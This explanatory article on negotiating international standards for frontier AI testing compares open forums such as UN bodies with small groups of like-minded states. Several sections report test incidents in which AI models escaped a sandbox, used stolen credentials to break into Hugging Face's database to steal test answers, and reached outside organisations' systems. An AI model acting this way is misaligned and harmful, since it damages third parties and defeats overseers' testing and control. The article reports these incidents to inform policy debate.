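# International standards for testing frontier AI: open forums and small groups of states

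## What is being negotiated, and where

International standards for testing frontier AI are shared written rules for finding out how dangerous the most capable AI models are. They set out what to test and how, who should do the testing, how to report the results, and which results call for action. No single set of rules applies worldwide. Since 2023, governments, developers and standards bodies have been drafting parts of one in several forums with different members, and much of the argument is about which forum should decide the rules.

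A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the term covers different models every year. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) ties the term to the most advanced models of the day. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, also goes by capability and sets no fixed threshold for a model's size or training compute, the computation used to train it. The report includes agents, which are systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little human help, and adds that tools and permissions also affect where the frontier lies. A model with a command line and a network connection can do things that the same model cannot do in a chat window, so a test result means little unless the tester describes the set-up.

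### A testing standard, part by part

In July 2026, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing whether two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, could carry out a cyberattack. During the test, the models broke into another company's systems. The account that OpenAI (2026) published afterwards shows unusually clearly how such a test works.

A standard has to start from a specific danger, because "cyberattack" is too broad to test. A model might break into systems by itself, or it might help a person who lacks the skill to do so. To measure the second danger, testers compare people who have the model's help with people who don't. OpenAI was measuring what models could do alone.

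Tests also differ in the tasks they set. Many cyber tests use "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must analyse or exploit a vulnerable system to recover a piece of hidden information, the flag (The Irish Times, *Anthropic's Claude AI models hack into 3 outside groups during testing*, 2026). OpenAI used ExploitGym, a benchmark (a fixed, scored set of tasks) that pushes models towards advanced attacks along complex paths. Other tests measure whether a model can sustain a long operation through a simulated network. A model that scores well on short puzzles may not be able to sustain a long operation, so two countries that both test for cyber risk may be measuring different things.

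How hard testers try to draw out the ability matters as much as the tasks. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests and add classifiers, separate programs that screen inputs and outputs. OpenAI turned its classifiers off and used versions of the models that refused less, because it wanted to estimate the most the models could do. Testing with the safeguards on would instead have measured whether the safeguards hold. These two kinds of test can give sharply different results for the same model. In its later technical report, OpenAI concluded that the guardrails in its public products would have detected the July activity as unsafe. Testers also choose how many attempts a model gets and how much computing power it may use on each, and too few attempts or too little computing power can make a dangerous model look harmless.

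A standard that covers only the questions and the scoring would leave out access, both the tester's and the model's. The tester's access includes what they can reach, such as a public chat window, a version without safeguards, or the developer's internal records, and for how many days. The model's access matters too, as a test run by OpenAI showed. OpenAI used a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only link outwards was an internal program for fetching software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that program, moved across OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access, and searched for the answers to the test on Hugging Face, a company whose site developers use to store and share models and data. They used stolen credentials and other unknown flaws to get into Hugging Face's production database and took the solutions. OpenAI traced earlier signs of trouble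 to May, when there was unexpected use of the same package program, and to early July, when a compromise caused an outage.

The threshold is the level of measured ability at which some action is required. A hypothetical cyber threshold might be that the model, without human help, takes control of a company network with ordinary defences in at least one of ten attempts. Nearly every term in that example is open to negotiation. Testing can establish how often the model succeeds, but whether one success in ten is tolerable depends on how much risk a government or company will accept.

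For others to interpret the result, a report then has to include the model version, the safeguards in force, the number of attempts, the budget, and some check for cheating. The July episode shows why the check is needed. Models that steal the answer key can earn a high score. Readers who see only that score can't tell that it is weak evidence of skill at the tasks, or that the theft is strong evidence of an ability to break into real systems.

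The last item is the action that follows a test result, which could be more safeguards, a notice to a government, a delay, or a halt. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh recommend that, where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, developers set thresholds before deployment and keep the option of human takeover, reduced functions, rollback or shutdown. Without agreement on the action, an agreed test would produce comparable numbers that each developer could ignore.

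### Five kinds of rule

People use the word "standard" for texts of very different legal weight. The lightest is a best-practice document, which binds nobody and which a developer can ignore without breaking a promise. In August 2026, Irregular, a company that runs cyber tests for AI developers, said it was writing one on keeping models contained (Pardesi and Dey, 2026, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*).

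A voluntary commitment is not legally binding, but breaking it damages the reputation of those who made it. Governments' summit declarations are voluntary, and so is the United States' framework of June 2026. Under that framework, developers give the government access to their most powerful models for up to 30 days before a planned release, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s models gained unauthorised ‘real-world’ access during testing* (2026). Developers may be under more pressure to take part than the word "voluntary" suggests. Earlier in the year, the Trump administration had cited national security in blocking OpenAI and Anthropic from launching their newest models, and it relented once it was satisfied with their safety assurances.

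A technical standard is a detailed specification from a standards body. The main international body for AI standards is a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), two private organisations in which national delegations have equal votes. Compliance is voluntary, and a company that falls short mostly risks losing customers who insist on it. But a standard can become binding once lawmakers refer to it in regulation, according to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), a policy brief on who should write rules for frontier AI. The European Union uses standards this way, and European standards bodies are drafting the ones meant to support its AI Act.

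A national law binds everyone in its jurisdiction, whether or not they agreed to it, and a regulator or court can fine a company or keep its product off the market. Its weakness for setting international standards is that its jurisdiction is limited. A treaty can apply across borders, but it binds only the states that join it, and it usually affects a developer only after the developer's government has turned it into domestic rules. The consequences of a breach depend on the treaty's terms, which can provide for very little. No treaty yet prescribes tests for frontier models.

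### The summits

Most of the international texts so far come from a series of summits that began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration. They named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern and said developers had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing, but they did not agree on any test. A smaller group went further at the same meeting. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) announced that "like-minded governments and AI companies" would work together on testing new models before release, and that Britain and the United States were setting up AI safety institutes, government bodies with the technical staff to do the testing. The split between a broad declaration and a narrower testing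 arrangement dates from this first summit.

The Seoul summit in May 2024 produced several texts with different signatories. Ten countries (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States) and the European Union signed the Seoul Declaration, which includes a promise to promote international standards. China did not sign it. An annex on safety science led to the Network, a group of government-backed bodies that test models together. It now has ten members. A wider group of 27 nations signed a ministerial statement. The UK government announced that in it they agreed for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds, including for models that could help someone build biological or chemical weapons.

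Sixteen companies signed their own text at Seoul, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They came from countries including the United States, China and the United Arab Emirates, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. Each promised to publish a framework for measuring its models' risks and to say at what point a severe risk would be intolerable unless it was reduced. The UK government reported that, in the extreme case, they promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below the threshold. The companies would set the thresholds themselves, taking advice from governments "as appropriate". The Chinese developer Zhipu.ai accepted these testing commitments, although China is not a signatory to the summit's main declaration. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI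 Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

That was the month of the next summit, in Paris. China signed the closing statement there, and the United States and Britain declined to.

The United States and China both came back to endorse the New Delhi Declaration in February 2026. Fortune (2026) counted 88 countries and international organisations behind it when it appeared, and the list published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 92 entries, including Russia and Iran. The declaration is mostly about access to AI and its economic benefits. Its passage on security supports "industry-led voluntary measures" and a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and best practices that anyone may adapt, but the declaration sets no threshold and does not require testing.

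The next meeting is due in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, back to back with a yearly conference of the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. Switzerland has set two priorities: using AI to drive prosperity for all, and using it safely and responsibly, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026). Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* gives the motto as "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and names Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, as the Swiss delegate.

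### The incidents of summer 2026

Between New Delhi and the preparations for Geneva, testing became a matter for heads of government. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July 2026. Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and found three in which versions of its model, Claude, had got into outside organisations' systems. In one, according to The Irish Times, testers had given Claude a fictional company as its target, but the name matched a real website. Claude reached a database there with several hundred rows of live data. Meta reported a similar case on 5 August.

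The cases differ more than the headlines suggested. In the tests that Anthropic and Meta ran with Irregular, the internet connection was open by mistake, and Anthropic's instructions had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Irregular told Pardesi and Dey that the Meta case involved no "sandbox escape". OpenAI's models did escape, through a previously unknown flaw. Better checks on suppliers could have prevented the open connections, but OpenAI's case is harder to guard against because testers cannot list in advance the flaws that a more capable model may find.

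On 21 September Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, launched a joint statement with the leaders of 18 other countries and the European Commission. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) refers in its opening lines to systems "circumventing testing safeguards". The leaders want companies to accept mandatory tests before deployment and independent evaluation, and to give the evaluators enough access. They want governments to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

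The break-ins were probably one of several causes. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* also cites warnings from Anthropic staff that month about human extinction, and appeals by the heads of leading AI companies to slow development. As Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) observed, the Call is not binding, specifies no thresholds and creates no agency, and the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the names at its launch. Senior US and Chinese officials had met the day before the launch and pledged further talks on AI safety.

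### Three ways to choose the members

The September 2024 brief on AI safety institutes compares three possible memberships for a group that writes standards. It grades each on responsiveness (whether the rules can keep up with the technology), legitimacy (whether those affected trust the rules and had a part in making them) and expertise.

The brief rates the Seoul Declaration signatories, working through their safety institutes, high on responsiveness and expertise but low on legitimacy. A small group of like-minded governments can agree quickly and revise often, and its institutes do the underlying science themselves, but China and others might well reject the result as a rich countries' project. The brief proposes that this group set the standards that depend most on shared values and appetite for risk, such as safety thresholds. Another hoped-for benefit is an "AISI effect", in which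 outsiders copy the institutes' standards because of their reputation. In 2024, however, most of the institutes, including Britain's, had no mandate to write standards and would have needed more staff to do so.

The brief rates bringing the United States and China together, with or without the other Seoul signatories, high for expertise and medium on its other criteria. The two countries have the leading developers and plenty of people with experience in standards bodies. According to the brief, they could agree on rules that build trust, such as plans for responding to incidents. It identifies American suspicion of China's conduct in international bodies as the main obstacle and suggests that a small forum might ease it. China had no formal safety institute at the time of the brief. An organisation called the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance has since appeared, and Zeng, who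 works there, co-led the 2026 World Internet Conference report.

The brief uses the ISO and IEC committee as its model for a globally inclusive membership. It rates this model high on legitimacy but low on responsiveness and expertise, the opposite of its ratings for the Seoul group. In August 2024 the committee had 39 participating and 26 observing members, including Brazil, India and Rwanda. It had published 31 AI standards and was preparing 35 more. The committee usually revises a standard every five years, and its delegates tend to be generalists who rely on their home industries for advice. Under the brief's proposal, it would define common terms and make systems work together across borders.

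These grades are the brief's judgements, based on each group's features, and some could change. The committee may revise a standard whenever it chooses, and safety institutes could advise its delegates, which would raise its expertise. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* recommends using all three memberships at once, each for the standards that suit it. The map has no place for a later coalition like the one behind the September 2026 Call, which consists largely of middle powers (influential states that do not lead in building frontier models) and includes neither the United States nor China. It also gives developers no forum of their own. The brief would leave thresholds to like-minded states, but the leaders who signed the Call want all United Nations members to explore creating an institution to act on thresholds.

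### The main forums

The United Nations also held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, with several thousand people from more than 170 countries, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). In June, the G7, a group of rich democracies, promised closer coordination on advanced AI and discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to advanced American models, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. The G20, a broader group of large economies, has also adopted texts on AI. None of the forums in the table can currently compel a developer to run a test. The ISO and IEC committee comes closest, because a legislature can turn its standards into law.

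| Forum | Members | Legal force | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | Varies by summit; 92 endorsers at New Delhi | Non-binding declarations | Signed at Bletchley, Seoul and New Delhi, not at Paris | Signed at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi, not the Seoul Declaration |
| United Nations Global Dialogue | Open to all UN member states | Discussion only | Eligible as a UN member | Eligible as a UN member |
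| September 2026 Call | Leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission at launch; open to others | Non-binding | Not at launch | Not at launch |
| G20 | Large economies from several continents | Non-binding statements | Yes | Yes |
| G7 | Seven rich democracies, with the EU attending | Non-binding statements | Yes | No |
| The Network | Ten government-backed members | Technical cooperation; binds no developer | Yes | No |
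| US–China talks | Two governments | Political talks | Yes | Yes |
| ISO and IEC committee on AI | 39 participating and 26 observing members in August 2024 | Voluntary, unless a law refers to the standard | Yes | Yes |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 16 companies at Seoul; more since | Voluntary | Through its companies | Through its companies |

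## The case for forums open to every country

An open forum is a negotiating body that any state may join. People who want to settle testing rules in one usually argue first that a model built in California can do damage in Canberra or Nairobi, where governments have no say in how its developer tests it. Lawrence Wong, the prime minister of Singapore, gave this reason for signing the September Call, writing in a post that The Straits Times quoted that because the risks cross borders, "effective safeguards will require international cooperation".

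But an alliance of ten rich countries is international cooperation too, so defenders of open forums need further arguments. One is that states resist rules they had no part in making. When the UN General Assembly voted on the members of its AI panel in February 2026, Uruguay's representative spoke for China and the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, and recalled the bloc's demand for frameworks that "guarantee the fair inclusion of developing countries", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The Elders, a group of former leaders that Nelson Mandela founded, have also called for a more inclusive dialogue and object to treating AI as a race between a few countries or companies.

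The history of cybercrime law gives the claim about resistance mixed support. The Council of Europe, a regional human rights organisation, drafted a convention on cybercrime in 2001 with a few non-member countries, including the United States and Japan. More than 70 countries have since joined, including many outside Europe that had no part in the drafting. But India stayed out, partly because it had not helped to draft the text, and Russia campaigned for a rival treaty, which the UN General Assembly adopted in December 2024.

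Defenders also argue that a group without China cannot cover the frontier. A group of democracies could test every American and European model but have no access to a Chinese one before its release. If the developer then publishes that model for anyone to download, the group can test it but can no longer stop it from spreading. This is a good argument for including China, but not for including countries such as Paraguay, and talks between Washington and Beijing might serve just as well. The case for admitting every country therefore depends on the arguments about exposure and resistance.

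### What countries without frontier developers have at stake

Australia's experience shows how a country can be exposed to risks from frontier AI. On 23 September 2026, its prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The agent reached a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the government only months later, in a message to a general email address, according to 444's *A nagy AI-cégek figyelmeztették a világ vezetői hatalmait, milyen veszélyeket rejtenek* (2026), a Hungarian news report.

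If that account is right, Australia learned about the access when the company chose to write. Australia was a founding member of the Network, but its seat in that small testing group had not guaranteed it prompt notice. A rule requiring developers to report such incidents to the affected country would have helped more. Australia could pass that rule itself for companies that do business there. Kenya or Moldova could too, but they have much less leverage over a company in San Francisco, so an international rule would add most for countries like them.

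Countries that rely on foreign models can also lose access to them. In June 2026 a US government directive led Anthropic to disable two models for 18 days. Washington did not need any other government's agreement to issue it. A ministry abroad that had built its work around one of those models would have had no forum in which to ask what evidence justified the order or how long it would last. With agreed thresholds, other governments would at least know when to expect such an order. Washington would keep its power over companies on its own territory, and no proposal for an open forum calls for removing it.

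Close allies also depend on American permission for early access to US models. Until 11 October the Trump administration blocked US laboratories from giving that access to Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier AI, according to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). Supporters of open forums see this as evidence that a small group offers little protection when its strongest member changes its mind. But their own proposal has a similar problem, since an open forum's testers would need the same permission.

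Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council in September that the greatest danger lay more in the unequal distribution of powerful AI than in the technology itself, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي يحذّرون من «أخطار وجودية»*. He cited the divides between attackers and defenders, between large companies and everyone else, and between powerful states and the rest. On this view, a country needs the ability to test models as well as a vote on the rules, because a government that cannot check a result has to trust whoever produced it.

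### The text of the September 2026 Call

The *Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* is the most prominent statement of this position by heads of government. The short text contains three demands, each addressed to a different party.

The leaders ask companies for "mandatory pre-deployment testing". The word "mandatory" is strange here, because a test is mandatory only if someone else can require it. The signatories could require testing by law in their own countries, but they did not promise to do so.

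The leaders ask governments and regional organisations for common standards and incident reports, and also for countries "across all regions" to have scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation. They attached no money to this last request, but it comes closest to addressing Delangue's concern, and it probably helps to explain why Kenya and South Africa signed a text about models that neither country builds.

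The third demand is for UN members to explore creating an institution that could, among other things, convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. The leaders did not propose giving it the power to stop a model. Calling a meeting would still depend on test results showing that a model had crossed the threshold, so the institution would need the access for evaluators that the first demand asks companies to grant.

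The appeal's two sponsors are open to working outside the United Nations. Alexander Stubb told Politico, in an interview relayed by DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, that the Finnish side would prefer a body within the UN like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. But he wanted to keep the options open so that nobody would reject the idea merely because of the UN's name. Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway hoped that the G7 and Britain's coming G20 presidency would take it up, and called those groups somewhat more focused than the UN.

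Counts of the signatories differ because Finland supplied two names and the European Commission is not a state. At the launch there were 22 leaders from 20 countries, by the count in the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). The President of the Republic of Finland published the full list:

| Region | Signatories at launch |
|---|---|
| Nordic and Baltic | Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Iceland, Latvia, Norway |
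| Rest of Europe | Germany, Ireland, Moldova, Netherlands, Spain, European Commission |
| Middle East and Central Asia | Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates |
| Africa | Kenya, South Africa |
| Americas and Asia-Pacific | Australia, Canada, Singapore |

A day later, the Dutch government published a version listing 21 countries and the Commission (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The list includes several governments that would have difficulty qualifying for a club of like-minded democracies.

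The countries that did not sign matter more for testing. Stanciuc noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed, and DCNews added Italy and Poland. Two days before the launch, President Trump vowed not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026).

France and Britain have since moved closer to the signatories in other ways. On 9 November France joined Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, in a declaration on AI safety. The *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) commits them to a common framework for evaluating frontier models. It also commits them to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and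 to create a public repository, which could hold testing protocols and results.

Britain also wants global rules, but it is looking to the G20 for them. Its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Security Council that Britain would work towards "a single set of global principles and standards" (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). On 12 November Britain and Norway agreed to explore sharing best practices on testing between AISI and its Norwegian counterpart. They also want their initiatives to reinforce each other in multilateral forums. The *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026) creates no legal obligations.

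Five of the six states behind the Paris declaration had also signed the September Call, which asked all UN members to explore an institution. Within seven weeks of the Call, those five were working on evaluation with one other government and a group of companies. This suggests that some of the best-known supporters of open forums do not want to wait for one, though it doesn't refute the case for them.

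### The machinery at the United Nations

A new institution would build on mechanisms that are themselves new. In August 2025 the General Assembly, where every member state has one vote, established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates and serve for three years in a personal capacity. Secretary-General António Guterres said the panel would let all states take part on an equal footing, "regardless of their technological capacity", according to the United Nations' *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*.

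The United States forced a recorded vote on the appointments and lost by 117 to 2. Only Paraguay voted with it, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American representative called the panel and the accompanying Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The vote complicates the claim that states resist rules made without them, because the United States had a seat and a vote and still resisted. It is also home to several of the developers whose models the rules would cover.

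On 1 July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first assessment, the *Preliminary Report*, which covers seven areas from AI science to human rights. The panel's main warning was that safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. It also described a dilemma for governments, which need evidence to act well, but by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act. Capability thresholds are one way out of this dilemma, because states can agree in advance on what a given test result will trigger instead of waiting for harm. At the report's launch, panel co-chair Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, said that science cannot currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026).

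The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first brief on a single topic, the Hugging Face break-in, on 21 September, the day of the Call. Researchers had long warned that loss of control requires a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. Bengio said that all three had occurred together in a real system. The panel concluded that stopping this incident is no assurance that people can reliably control AI agents. It distinguished what the incident showed from what might follow, and did not predict a severe loss of control. Its most useful finding for the argument about forums was that a local failure could spread across national borders. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel suggested that keeping AI safe may now concern the shared security of states as well as how companies run themselves.

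The panel assesses other people's research. It does not run tests, and the General Assembly gave it no mandate to write standards.

Governments are supposed to discuss the panel's findings at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. El Salvador and Estonia chaired the process that led to the first meeting, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and the panel's report served as a common starting point. The second will be in New York in May 2027, after the panel's next annual report. The UN has also planned a plenary for 15 December 2026. Governments are clearly interested. The Center on International Cooperation noted that AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements at the General Assembly's opening debate in September, and that only five delegations had raised it four years earlier.

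### The Security Council meeting

France presided over the Security Council in September and convened a ministerial meeting on AI on the 23rd. It was the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control. The Council has only 15 members, five of which can veto its decisions, so it is not an open forum. But unlike the Dialogue, it can make decisions that bind every UN member.

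The heads of the two leading American developers asked for common rules. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for shared standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, along with fast systems for reporting incidents, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that all countries could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also asked for common testing standards, stronger evaluation and verification, and international reporting of serious incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

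Universal membership looks most practical for a ban like the one in Amodei's first suggestion. Almost no government gains from terrorists having biological weapons, so most states would give up little by joining. A threshold that could delay a commercially valuable model would require far greater concessions from the two or three states that host its developers.

The governments disagreed about the forum itself. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, urged states to write rules together within the UN, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026). China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulatory frameworks, emergency response and cross-border cooperation. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and wanted countries to build their own expertise and share best practices.

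Russia supported an inclusive dialogue among governments, but on different terms from France. Its deputy representative said that each state should decide on its own controls and that the dialogue should work by consensus. A forum run that way could include every country and still never produce a common test, so a government's support for open membership is weak evidence that it wants shared standards.

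### China's proposed organisation

China has proposed its own open forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Its premier, Li Qiang, announced the proposal in July 2025 at a conference in Shanghai, the likely headquarters. Xi Jinping promoted the idea that autumn at a summit of Asia-Pacific economies, but it was still a proposal at the end of 2025.

Chinese officials presented the organisation mainly as a way to spread the benefits of AI and narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, but it would also coordinate rules and technical standards. This could appeal to governments that worry more about access to AI than about testing it. Hosting the organisation would also give China influence over its staff, agenda and founding rules. States that distrust a standard from Washington or London because of who wrote it could distrust one from Shanghai for the same reason. Open membership does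 not make a forum neutral if one power designs it, which is an argument for using the UN or another existing body.

### An argument from trade law

Supporters of open standard-setting can also cite the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO). A country that makes safety tests a condition of sale creates a barrier to trade, which falls under the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade. Where a relevant international standard exists, members must use it as a basis for their technical regulations, unless it would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. A regulation that follows such a standard for certain aims, including safety, is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade unless a challenger rebuts that presumption.

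So it matters what counts as "international". The WTO's Appellate Body ruled on this in 2012 in *US – Tuna II (Mexico)*. The United States restricted the use of "dolphin-safe" labels on tuna, and Mexico argued that the American rules should have followed the definition in a regional dolphin conservation agreement to which both countries belonged. The Appellate Body disagreed. It held that an international standardising body must be open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members, and a country could join the dolphin agreement only by invitation. The existing parties decided on invitations by consensus, so any one of them could keep a newcomer out.

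By that test, a standard from the G7 or the Seoul signatories would not qualify, nor would one from the Network if its members choose who may join. A standard from the ISO and IEC committee is much more likely to qualify. Letting other states sign a finished text is probably not enough, because the Appellate Body relied on a WTO committee decision that calls for openness at every stage of drafting. The Paris declaration and the September Call are open for endorsement, but a standard that a few governments drafted and then offered for signature would have the same weakness as the dolphin agreement.

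None of this makes a club's standards unlawful. Its members can still write them into national law, but they lose the presumption and have to defend the law on its merits.

It is less clear how far the argument applies to AI. The agreement on technical barriers covers goods, so it would apply to a car, robot or medical device with a model inside. Most people use a frontier model over the internet, which looks more like a service, and governments have never settled how to classify software that users download. Services fall under the General Agreement on Trade in Services, which has a similar definition of relevant organisations, requiring them to be open to all WTO members, but a much weaker duty on international standards. When judging whether a country's technical standards undermine its commitments, a panel must take account of the international standards that the country applies. This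 provision covers only sectors that the country agreed to open, and many of those commitments date from the 1990s.

Governments could also invoke the WTO's security exceptions, and they would surely try to for models that might help build weapons. Even a clear ruling might have no effect, because a losing government can stall a case by appealing it. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019, because the United States blocked new appointments. Trade law gives states a modest reason to pass test methods and reporting formats through an open body like the ISO and IEC committee, but very little reason to negotiate danger thresholds at the UN.

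### Objections and replies

In an open letter in October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, asked for an international body to oversee containment standards, which are rules for keeping a model isolated during tests, and to keep a registry of serious incidents. Some critics doubt that the summer's incidents call for a new institution. Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, said the same month that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue systems. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, has argued that the incidents mostly reflect engineering failures. His diagnosis does not really count against the proposal, because shared engineering rules are a natural remedy if bad engineering let the models out. The panel's brief cites aviation as a field that learned to manage its risks partly through incident reports and independent scrutiny.

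The objection that global agreements are too slow is harder to answer. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reports the response to the September Call from Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin. Spielkamp said a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on. He argued that the EU and the US government could act now by enforcing European law and existing laws against hacking, and by making developers liable. Governments can enforce current laws while they negotiate, so the disagreement is about which to prioritize. Spielkamp's proposal also relies on the EU and the US, which offers little reassurance to countries with no influence over either.

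Supporters can also cite the UN panel's speed, though 40 experts summarising evidence can move faster than 193 governments negotiating duties. The panel published its first report less than five months after its members' terms began, and its brief on the Hugging Face break-in two months after OpenAI disclosed the incident. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is a better example because its design allows quick updates. Every UN member is a party. If the parties cannot reach consensus, they can tighten existing limits by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developing and developed countries. The change then binds all of them without new ratification. An AI agreement could fix the duty to test in a treaty and let a technical body revise the tests. The initial negotiation would still take time, and some critics expect a text that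 everyone can sign to be weak.

The same example partly answers the objection about vetoes. Within the UN, vetoes apply only in the Security Council, and the General Assembly appointed its panel over American opposition. A majority could create a testing institution in the same way, but it could not make the United States join or get evaluators into OpenAI's or Anthropic's laboratories. For rules about frontier models, an American refusal would therefore do most of the damage of a veto, whatever the voting procedure. The problem is slightly smaller because the companies themselves have asked for common standards and could cooperate voluntarily unless their government told them to stop.

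Critics also doubt that the UN could judge a test. It has no laboratory for frontier models, and it is short of money. Under the resolution on the panel and the Dialogue, Guterres was to support them within existing resources. At a press conference in early 2026, a journalist asked how a system with no money would do that, and Guterres said he was confident that funding would come, according to a UN transcript. A body that tested models itself would need specialist staff and a lot of computing power, so it would cost far more than a panel.

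Supporters reply that national institutes could run the tests while the central institution agreed on methods, reporting and access. Members of the Network have already run joint tests in several languages, and the signatories of the Paris declaration recognised the Network's role in making results "more comparable and accessible to countries across different regions". Singapore's safety institute helps to develop evaluation tools, according to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*, so useful expertise exists in a country without a leading frontier developer.

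This division of labour would make an open forum affordable, but it would leave most of the testing to the few governments that can already do it. Other states would vote on the methods but would still have to take the results largely on trust. The September signatories' request for expertise and trusted evaluation in every region is meant to address this, but training evaluators in Nairobi or Astana would take years, and nobody has yet offered to fund it.

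## The case for small groups of like-minded states

Only a few governments can test a frontier model today, and some people conclude that those governments should write the rules without waiting for everyone else. They favour a small club that chooses its members and can keep benefits from outsiders. They disagree about who should be in it. Some want a group of democracies led by the United States, since it hosts most of the leading developers. Others want middle powers to go ahead without the United States.

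### Why keep the group small

A smaller group of states can agree faster. Suppose that a forum works by consensus and that each state has a 95% chance of accepting some strict clause. The chance that all of them accept it would be about 60% for ten states, but about one in 20,000 for the 193 members of the United Nations. The real gap is smaller, because governments often vote in blocs and an open forum can decide by majority, but it helps explain why texts that everyone can sign tend to be mild. Mint's opinion column *With China and the US locked in an AI race* dismissed the New Delhi Declaration as "empty language" that dozens of countries could sign without changing anything.

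But quick agreement depends at least as much on shared aims as on small numbers. The presidents of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen in November 2026, and Gideon Rachman judged in *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026) that they agreed on nothing of significance. Supporters therefore want groups that are like-minded as well as small.

Governments that trust each other can also share material that they could never publish. A test of whether a model helps people make a biological weapon contains questions and answers that could help someone make one. A report on how testers broke a model's safeguards is close to a set of instructions for breaking them. Leaked questions can also end up in a model's training data, which ruins the test. Allies that already exchange intelligence have secure channels for sharing this material. But this argument applies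 only to methods and raw results. An open forum could still write the rules on who must test and when, because those rules contain nothing secret. Trust can also lapse, as Britain found when Washington stopped American laboratories from giving AISI early access to their models.

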